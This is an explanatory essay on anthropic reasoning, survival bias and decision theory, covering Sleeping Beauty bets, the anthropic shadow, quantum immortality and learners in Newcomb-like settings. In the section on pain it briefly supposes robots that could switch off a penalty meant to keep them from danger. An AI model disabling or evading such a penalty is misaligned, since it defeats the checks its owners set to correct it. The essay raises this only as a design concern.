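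Doing nothing also has to be safe. That is a reasonable assumption for a delivery robot at home, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Learning by selection

A population can learn about a fatal action even if no member remembers a death and nobody counts the deaths. Suppose 500 robots inherit a rule to cross bridges with a 1% risk, and another 500 a rule to take a safe detour. Every ten days, the owner replaces the robots that fell with copies of randomly chosen survivors. After 20 rounds, the share of robots that cross has dropped from 50% to about 12%.

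No robot remembers the deaths, but they changed what later robots inherited. The process destroyed about 560 robots, whereas an owner who kept count could have expected to detect the danger after losing about three. It also favours any robot that survives, including one that never leaves its shed. If the owner wants deliveries, she has to consider them when choosing which robots to copy.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as learning at two such levels. An inner process learns quickly but may pursue the wrong thing, while a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, removes the learners that go too far wrong. The outer process is slow because it gives little information. A company makes millions or billions of decisions and then survives or goes bankrupt, and that outcome doesn't show which decisions were responsible. Across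 many companies, though, good decisions will be more common among the survivors.

Selection also requires survivors to pass on what made them survive. Branwen argues that companies are bad at this. A successful company can open a new division, but the division may inherit none of what made the company successful, so companies don't steadily improve as bacteria do. Robots that run on software are closer to bacteria, because their owner can copy the software exactly.

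Branwen discusses a DeepMind project that combined the two levels to train 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned from points it earned during a match, while an outer process replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. The aim was to win, but a win or loss gives too little information to learn from quickly, and an agent that only collected points might neglect its team.

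Branwen thinks pain has a similar function in animals. An animal can't learn from its own death, but it can inherit a strong dislike of the injuries that tend to come before death. It then gets frequent feedback while it is still alive. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they can understand the danger.

A warning that isn't unpleasant doesn't seem to be enough. Branwen recounts attempts to make gloves and socks for patients who had lost their sense of pain, to warn them about heat and pressure. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. If the robots' owner adds a penalty for leaning too far over the edge of a bridge, she should therefore make sure that the robots can't turn the penalty off.

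## Choosing a policy before conditioning on survival

A robot that has learned all it can about a bridge still has to decide whether to cross it. It can decide each morning, using what it believes as a survivor. Alternatively, its owner can choose a rule before the first crossing and have the robot follow it for as long as it survives. The *ex ante policy* is the rule with the highest expected value before the first crossing. To find it, the owner has to count the futures in which the robot is destroyed as well as those in which it survives.

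Anthropic decision theory (ADT) applies this idea to people who don't know how many copies of them exist. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) uses only facts that supporters of SSA and SIA both accept, such as the chance that a fair coin lands heads.

### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is, then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, the experiment is over. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she should give tails a probability of 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA.

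Armstrong adds a bet. Every time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can work out on Sunday how much to pay for it. On tails she will get two offers, and since she can't tell the days apart, she will accept both or refuse both. If she wants the largest total profit, buying at a price of x is worth:

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

This is positive for any price below 2/3, or about 67p. But Beauty might think of her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and care about their average profit. In that case buying is worth:

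½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

She should then pay no more than 50p. At 60p, buying gains 10p by the first measure and loses 10p by the second. Both Beauties used a probability of 1/2 for tails in their calculations and differ only in their goals, but the first bets as if the probability were 2/3 and the second as if it were 1/2.

Armstrong's first principle, *anthropic diachronic consistency*, is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something else. So when Beauty wakes on Monday, she still has to do what she decided on Sunday. She could bind herself by leaving money with somebody who releases it only on certain terms. On Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self to anything, because she won't remember the commitment.

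In some versions of the problem there is no Sunday, because a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. Under the principle of *irrelevant outside details*, it doesn't matter how the agents came to face the decision if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same, so the created people should pay what Beauty would pay for the coupon. To make this plausible, Armstrong imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday. She would have no reason to pay to get those memories back before deciding about the coupon.

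Selfish agents need a third principle, *irrelevant inside details*. It requires agents to make the same decisions in two situations if the same combinations of decisions are possible in both and each agent values each combination equally in both. The value of buying also depends on what "selfish" means. Suppose the machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White on heads, with equal chances, and both on tails. If Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, Snow White's losses are worth 0 to her, and buying is worth ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x). If she cares about whichever woman exists on heads, buying is worth ½(−x) + ½(1 − x).

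| What Beauty cares about | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|
| Total profit of her copies | 67p |
| Average profit of her copies | 50p |
| Average profit, including ten other people who get no offer | 65p |
| Only Sleeping Beauty | 67p |
| Herself on tails, and whoever exists on heads | 50p |

The third row has a problem similar to a known one with SSA, whose probabilities depend on who is in the reference class. Armstrong points out that an average also depends on whom you include in it. But Beauty can decide whom to include by asking whom she cares about.

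He uses this to explain the doomsday argument. Suppose events X and Y each have a 50% chance of happening. If X happens, humanity survives and there will be 200 billion humans in total. Otherwise there will be 100 billion. Y has no effect on the population. An agent who cares about average wealth must choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. The Y coupon is worth 1.5 times as much to her, because a pound raises the average more in a smaller population, and only the Y coupon can pay out in the smaller one. She therefore bets as if extinction were more likely than she believes it is.

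### Decisions that go together

Beauty's copies are identical, so they can count on each other to decide alike. For agents that differ, Armstrong introduces *linkings*, which are restrictions on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach, such as "we will both decide the same way". A linking is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because both agents will reason from that belief to the same decision.

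An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises its expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. For example, suppose each copy of Beauty has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, and values the coupon 5p more if she does. The copies can't assume they will agree at every price, since at 70p one who likes the colour might buy and one who doesn't would refuse. But they can believe they will agree at any price below 67p or above 72p, and that belief will be true.

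Armstrong wrote ADT for bets between agents whose decisions are linked. It is not a learning algorithm, because it has no rule for improving an estimate from experience and an agent must know the probabilities before using it. It also has no way to divide the gains when agents with different interests prefer different linkings, so Armstrong doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

### A sure loss in a white room

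For the coupon, Beauty can skip the planning on Sunday and still decide well when she wakes. *Causal decision theory* counts only the effects of the present choice, while *evidential decision theory* also counts what that choice indicates about other choices. If Beauty is a causal decision theorist who gives tails a probability of 2/3, she considers one coupon at a time and pays up to 67p. If she is an evidential decision theorist who gives tails a probability of 1/2, she assumes that on tails she buys two coupons, and she also pays up to 67p.

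Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a proof by Briggs that neither of these Beauties would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, and Conitzer constructs a case where she doesn't.

The researchers now always wake Beauty on both days. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a second bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is *not* grey. If she accepts every offer, she loses 2 however the coins land.

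The first bet is good. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. The three possible sequences of rooms are equally likely: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. In the last two, she also wakes in a black room. As an evidential decision theorist, she assumes she would make the same choice there, so accepting would gain her 9 twice. In the first, she would lose 24. Accepting has an expected value of (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4, so she accepts.

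On Sunday she would have calculated an even chance of losing 24 or gaining 18, an average loss of 3. In the white room, she can rule out the sequence black then grey, the one where accepting in a black room loses money, so, as Conitzer explains, she is judging that choice by a biased selection of cases. If she had chosen her whole policy on Sunday, she would have accepted only the first bet, for an average gain of 1.

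### A device that may kill its user

Choosing a policy in advance can also help when the agent may die. Suppose a device is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of killing its user on each use. The user gains g from each use they survive and loses L if they die. They have survived three uses and must decide whether to try a fourth.

If 32 people have such devices, 16 safe and 16 dangerous, then after three uses each, we expect all 16 people with safe devices to be alive but only two of those with dangerous ones. A survivor therefore has a 1/9 chance of holding a dangerous device. If all 18 survivors use their devices again, we expect one to die. The fourth use is worth it on average if the gain g is more than 1/17 of L, the loss from death.

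Now suppose the users choose a rule before anybody touches a device. The rule is to go ahead with a fourth use after surviving three. Under this rule, a user has a 17/32 chance of surviving the fourth use (½ + ½ × 1/16) and a 1/32 chance of dying on it (½ × 1/16). The rule is better than stopping after three if:

(17/32)g > (1/32)L

This gives the same threshold, L/17. The two calculations agree because the survivor's probabilities are these divided by 18/32, the chance of surviving three uses, and dividing both sides by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

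An agent that doesn't treat its survival as evidence still believes there is a 1/2 chance that its device is dangerous. It therefore puts its chance of dying on the fourth use at 1/4 and goes ahead only if ¾g > ¼L, or g > L/3. If g is L/10, this agent will refuse. But if all 18 survivors accepted, they would gain a total of 1.7L and lose L.

| How the agent treats survival | Assumed chance of death on the fourth use | Gain it requires |
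|---|---|---|
| Counts its past survival as evidence | 1/18 | More than L/17 |
| Treats its past survival as no evidence | 1/4 | More than L/3 |
| Counts only future outcomes that it survives | 0 | Anything above zero |

Continuing can be worthwhile even when starting was not. If all 32 people plan to use their devices four times, they will have 79 successful uses in total and 15 of them will die. The plan is worth it only if g is greater than 15/79 of L, or about 19%. If g is a tenth of L, committing to four uses is not worth it, but a fourth use is worth it for someone who has already survived three.

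### Would a believer in the shadow choose to keep believing?

Christopher King uses a similar example to argue that the anthropic shadow is *reflectively inconsistent*, meaning that people who reason with it should, by their own way of making decisions, choose to stop. He accepts that nobody lives through their own extinction, but rejects the claim that survivors must therefore change how they update on evidence.

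In his example, you play a game with a coin that is as deadly as the device. Before every toss, you state the probability p that you will die, and a friend receives this many cookies:

1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²)

Here x is 1 if you die and 0 if you live. Your friend gets the cookies either way, so you should want your forecasts to be accurate even when you won't be there to see the result. Suppose you have survived seven tosses. If you count this as evidence, you will say the chance of dying on the next one is 1/258. If you don't, you will still say 1/4. Before the game begins, you would expect a policy of saying 1/4 at that point to lose your friend about 30 cookies in that round alone. You would therefore prefer to commit to ordinary updating, which counts survival as evidence.

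King also argues more generally that the best policy must treat survival as evidence. Suppose that instead of dying, you became a ghost that could only do nothing, and that this outcome had exactly the same utility as your death. Every policy would be worth the same as before, so the best policy would be the same too. But the ghost would still exist and could know that it had lost, so a living player would learn something from not being one. The best policy in the ghost version therefore treats survival as evidence, and the best policy in the real version must do the same. Thomas makes the corresponding argument about what survivors should believe.

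King applies the same reasoning to a particle accelerator that keeps breaking down just before it can run. If a breakdown is equally likely whether or not the machine is deadly, it is no evidence that the machine would have destroyed the world. Some people have wondered whether it is, since only the worlds where a deadly machine broke down would still have people in them. But if the chance of a breakdown is 10% in both cases, the chance that the machine breaks down *and* you are alive afterwards is also 10% in both cases.

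If the breakdowns continued, it would be more reasonable to suspect a common cause, such as a bad power supply. King calls a hidden cause that protects people from death an "anthropic angel". Evidence for such a cause would be a reason to expect more protection and worry less. Somebody who believes in the anthropic shadow would take the same breakdowns as a reason to worry more.

### Objections to King's argument

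One critic of Thomas's argument described a game where a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. Everyone who survives many draws has seen no red balls, so they will all think another draw is safe, however many red balls the jar contains. The critic concluded that survivors should keep the beliefs they had before playing. But as with the earlier survivors of 20 safe rounds, some players are too confident and others have jars that are safer than they think, and these errors balance out. The critic later simulated the game and withdrew the objection.

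Surviving a round of Russian roulette with one bullet and an unknown number of chambers is evidence about how many chambers the gun has. A player survives 5/6 of the time with six chambers and half the time with two, so survival favours six chambers over two by 5 to 3. Another critic used two rounds of this game to argue that the results of a deadly round are useless as evidence because only survivors see them. He accepted that surviving the first round proves the gun has more than one chamber, but wrongly thought it showed nothing else.

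A harder problem is that King's argument works only if the agent could have chosen a policy before the danger. The device's user could have done this, but nobody could have chosen a policy before the universe began. King admits that his argument therefore doesn't refute the doomsday argument, and that strictly speaking he can't apply his reasoning to the Cold War dangers that came before his birth. *Anthropics made easy?* treats it as obvious that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, although its author had realised this only a few months earlier.

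Armstrong's principle of irrelevant outside details could fill this gap, because it lets people reason as if they had started from an earlier point. But the answer can depend on which starting point they imagine. Suppose a company has given out thousands of devices, which are equally likely to be all safe or all dangerous. Either way, some users are bound to survive three uses. The company then hires you to take over from one of these survivors.

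You would have been hired whichever kind of device it was, so the three safe uses give you no evidence about which kind it is. You have a 1/4 chance of dying on the next use and should demand a gain of more than L/3. A policy chosen on the day you were hired would have the same threshold. The user you replaced had risked his own life three times, so his threshold was only L/17. You both know the same facts about the device, but your thresholds differ because each of you follows the policy that was best from your own starting point.

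The case for the anthropic shadow is strongest for newcomers like you. King accepts that a newcomer and a long-time survivor can differ in this way, but he finds it very unnatural to treat the dangers of the Cold War differently because of when he was born.

### Quantum immortality

The last row of the device table describes an agent that leaves out the futures in which it dies. Of the 18 people who try a fourth use, it considers only the 17 who live. All 17 gain something, so the agent would use the device again for any gain, however small, even if it knew the device was dangerous.

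Some people defend this way of thinking with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Since nobody experiences a branch in which they are dead, believers in *quantum immortality* expect to always find themselves in one where they survived.

Miller and Turchin give an example of the odd conclusions you can reach by assuming you will survive. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of π, which you don't know. During the night, someone tosses seven quantum coins. You wake up if your guess is right or if all seven coins land heads. Otherwise, you die in your sleep. If you are sure that you will wake, you might reason that a right guess, at 1 in 10, is a much more likely explanation than seven heads, at 1 in 128. By that reasoning, you should believe before you fall asleep that your guess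 is probably right. But the digit is the same in every quantum branch, so your confidence in waking can't have made your guess any better.

If 1,280 people play this game and spread their guesses evenly over the ten digits, 128 of them guess correctly. The coins save about nine of the other 1,152. That leaves 137 people in the morning, 93% of whom guessed correctly. Somebody who wakes up should therefore be 93% confident of the guess, while somebody about to fall asleep should be 10% confident. The two figures are consistent because the second also counts the 1,143 people who will die.

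Conditioning on survival in advance is sometimes correct. Suppose that before you go to sleep, someone offers you an even-money bet that your guess is right, to be settled in the morning. If you don't care what happens to your money after you die, you should take the bet, because you will win it on 93% of the mornings when you wake. Miller and Turchin make a related point about long-term investments, which benefit investors only if they survive. But this reasoning only justifies ignoring the money you lose in the futures where you die. You should still count the death itself, since an agent that ignored both would play the game for a prize of £1.

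Miller and Turchin suggest three responses to the puzzle. You could give up on estimating probabilities (or ignore quantum immortality), accept that you can predict the digit, or suppose that events which help you survive later are already more likely now. They call the last a "future anthropic shadow". Their example is a war over Taiwan, which could save people from dangerous AI by cutting off chip supplies. They admit that they haven't shown how such an effect could work.

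The many-worlds interpretation doesn't require any of this. Physicists give branches different weights, which match the ordinary probabilities of quantum mechanics. An agent that cares about branches in proportion to their weights, including those where it is dead, will still demand L/17 for a fourth use of the device. An agent that didn't mind dying would accept any gain, but that amounts to setting L to zero, and quantum mechanics gives no reason to do so.

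### When learners already have the right average

An ordinary reinforcement learner with complete records doesn't need anthropic decision theory to value the device. It only has to average the returns of all the episodes that started:

(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

Here N is the number of episodes started, and G₁ to G_N are their returns. If 18 people try a fourth use and one dies, the average return is (17g − L)/18, which is positive when g is greater than L/17. Unlike the survivors' average of g, this average estimates ex ante value directly.

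The average describes the policy that the agents were following, which matters when the environment reacts to the policy itself. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and nothing if she expected you to take both. You would want to commit beforehand to taking only the opaque box, but once the boxes are in front of you, taking both always gets you $1,000 more.

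Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study *value-based* learners, which keep an estimated value for each action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 per round and always taking both earns 5. But under any given policy, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that takes one box 90% of the time records an average of 9 for one box and 14 for both, so it starts taking both more often. If its policy stops changing, it will be taking both boxes every round and earning 5.

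They prove that if such a learner explores enough and its estimates become accurate, it can only settle on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is among the best available to an agent following it. In some environments, no optimal policy is ratifiable.

A learner may also never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, you must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will wait in the city where he predicts you will be. The best policy is to choose at random with equal probability, which saves you half the time. A common type of learner, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally tries another, can't learn this policy. Whichever city it prefers becomes the dangerous one, so its preference keeps changing.

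Bell and colleagues expect milder versions of this to be common. For example, other drivers might cut in front of self-driving cars once they know the cars are cautious. An experiment wouldn't reveal this if each car chose randomly every day between careful and aggressive driving, because other drivers couldn't know which style to expect. To estimate ex ante value here, the designer would have to run each policy long enough for people to learn to expect it, and compare the averages for whole policies instead of single actions. The device doesn't react to its users' policies, so a learner can safely value each use of it separately.

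### Changing beliefs to match the policy

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but might be persuaded to take one. If the predictor predicts your choice by simulating you, you could be the simulation, and your choice would then decide whether she fills the opaque box. If you think the probability that you are the simulation is 1/2, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both (½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000).

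In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the other parts of the environment respond smoothly to small changes in the agent's policy, there is always a set of beliefs about where the agent might be that makes the ex ante best policy acceptable to causal decision theory. If the response can jump, no reasonable theory of such beliefs always works. The proofs also assume that the simulations and other dependent agents make their random choices independently.

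Even where the method works, it may permit policies other than the best one. In one example, a prisoner chooses how often to cooperate with a twin who reasons much as she does. Cooperating about 88% of the time is best, and causal decision theory permits it once she has the right beliefs. But it also permits her never to cooperate, or to cooperate about 36% of the time, which is the worst possible policy. An agent that wants the ex ante best policy therefore still has to compare the policies.

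### Robots that are copied

Vanessa Kosoy considers a population of reinforcement learners that the environment can copy, or whose memories it can partly erase. Suppose a robot at home always goes to the bridge, and a robot at the bridge turns into two, one at home and one still at the bridge. We start with one robot at home. After two steps there are two robots, and one of them remembers starting with "home, bridge, bridge". After three steps there are three robots, and two of them remember that start. The share of robots with that memory has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although the past has not changed.

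The mix of memories among robots can also depend on what the robots do later. Suppose a coin toss sends each robot left or right, and the robot then presses a button. Button A duplicates the robots on the left, and button B duplicates those on the right. Two thirds of the robots will remember being sent left if they always press A, but only one third will if they always press B. Killing half the robots on the right would leave the survivors with the same mix of memories as duplicating those on the left.

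An ordinary learner assumes that a coin's behaviour doesn't depend on which button the learner presses afterwards, so it can't represent this environment correctly. Kosoy's solution uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which an agent considers many possible sets of probabilities and plans for the worst one. The robot imagines an opponent called Murphy, who picks a moment and guesses how the robot will behave until then. Murphy simulates the whole population under that guess, chooses one simulated robot at random, and gives its experiences to the real robot.

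If our robot departs from the guess or reaches the chosen moment, it receives the highest possible reward from then on. Murphy wants it to receive as little as possible, so he has to guess correctly. The robot's imagined experiences then match those of a random member of the population at whatever moment Murphy picked. Kosoy argues that robots that learn this hypothesis should eventually do almost as well on average as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy expects this to be the best average any policy could achieve, but leaves that to be checked.

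The proposal measures success by the average utility of the robots in the population at a late time. If dead robots drop out of that population, a policy that made a few robots rich and destroyed the rest would score well. The agent that counts only the 17 survivors makes the same mistake. An owner who cares about all the robots she sent out would have to keep the dead ones in the average.

### The missing death rate

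Armstrong's theory starts from the probabilities an outsider would give to the possible worlds. In the device example, the outsider gave an even chance that the device was dangerous and a one in two chance that a dangerous device would kill. Somebody had to provide both numbers, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If 99% of devices were dangerous instead of half, a user who had survived three uses should demand a gain of about 86% of L before trying a fourth. If only 1% were dangerous, a gain of about 0.063% of L would be enough.

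The bridge robot can't get these numbers from ADT. It could adopt the best ex ante policy for a bridge with a 1% or a 5% chance of collapse, but it can't use ADT to find out which bridge it is on. A hundred safe crossings favour the 1% bridge by about 62 to 1, provided that a collapse would have ended this robot's own record. Whether that is enough depends on how likely each bridge was before the crossings, which the robot has to learn from an inspector, from the owner's count of fallen robots or from knowledge of how bridges fail.
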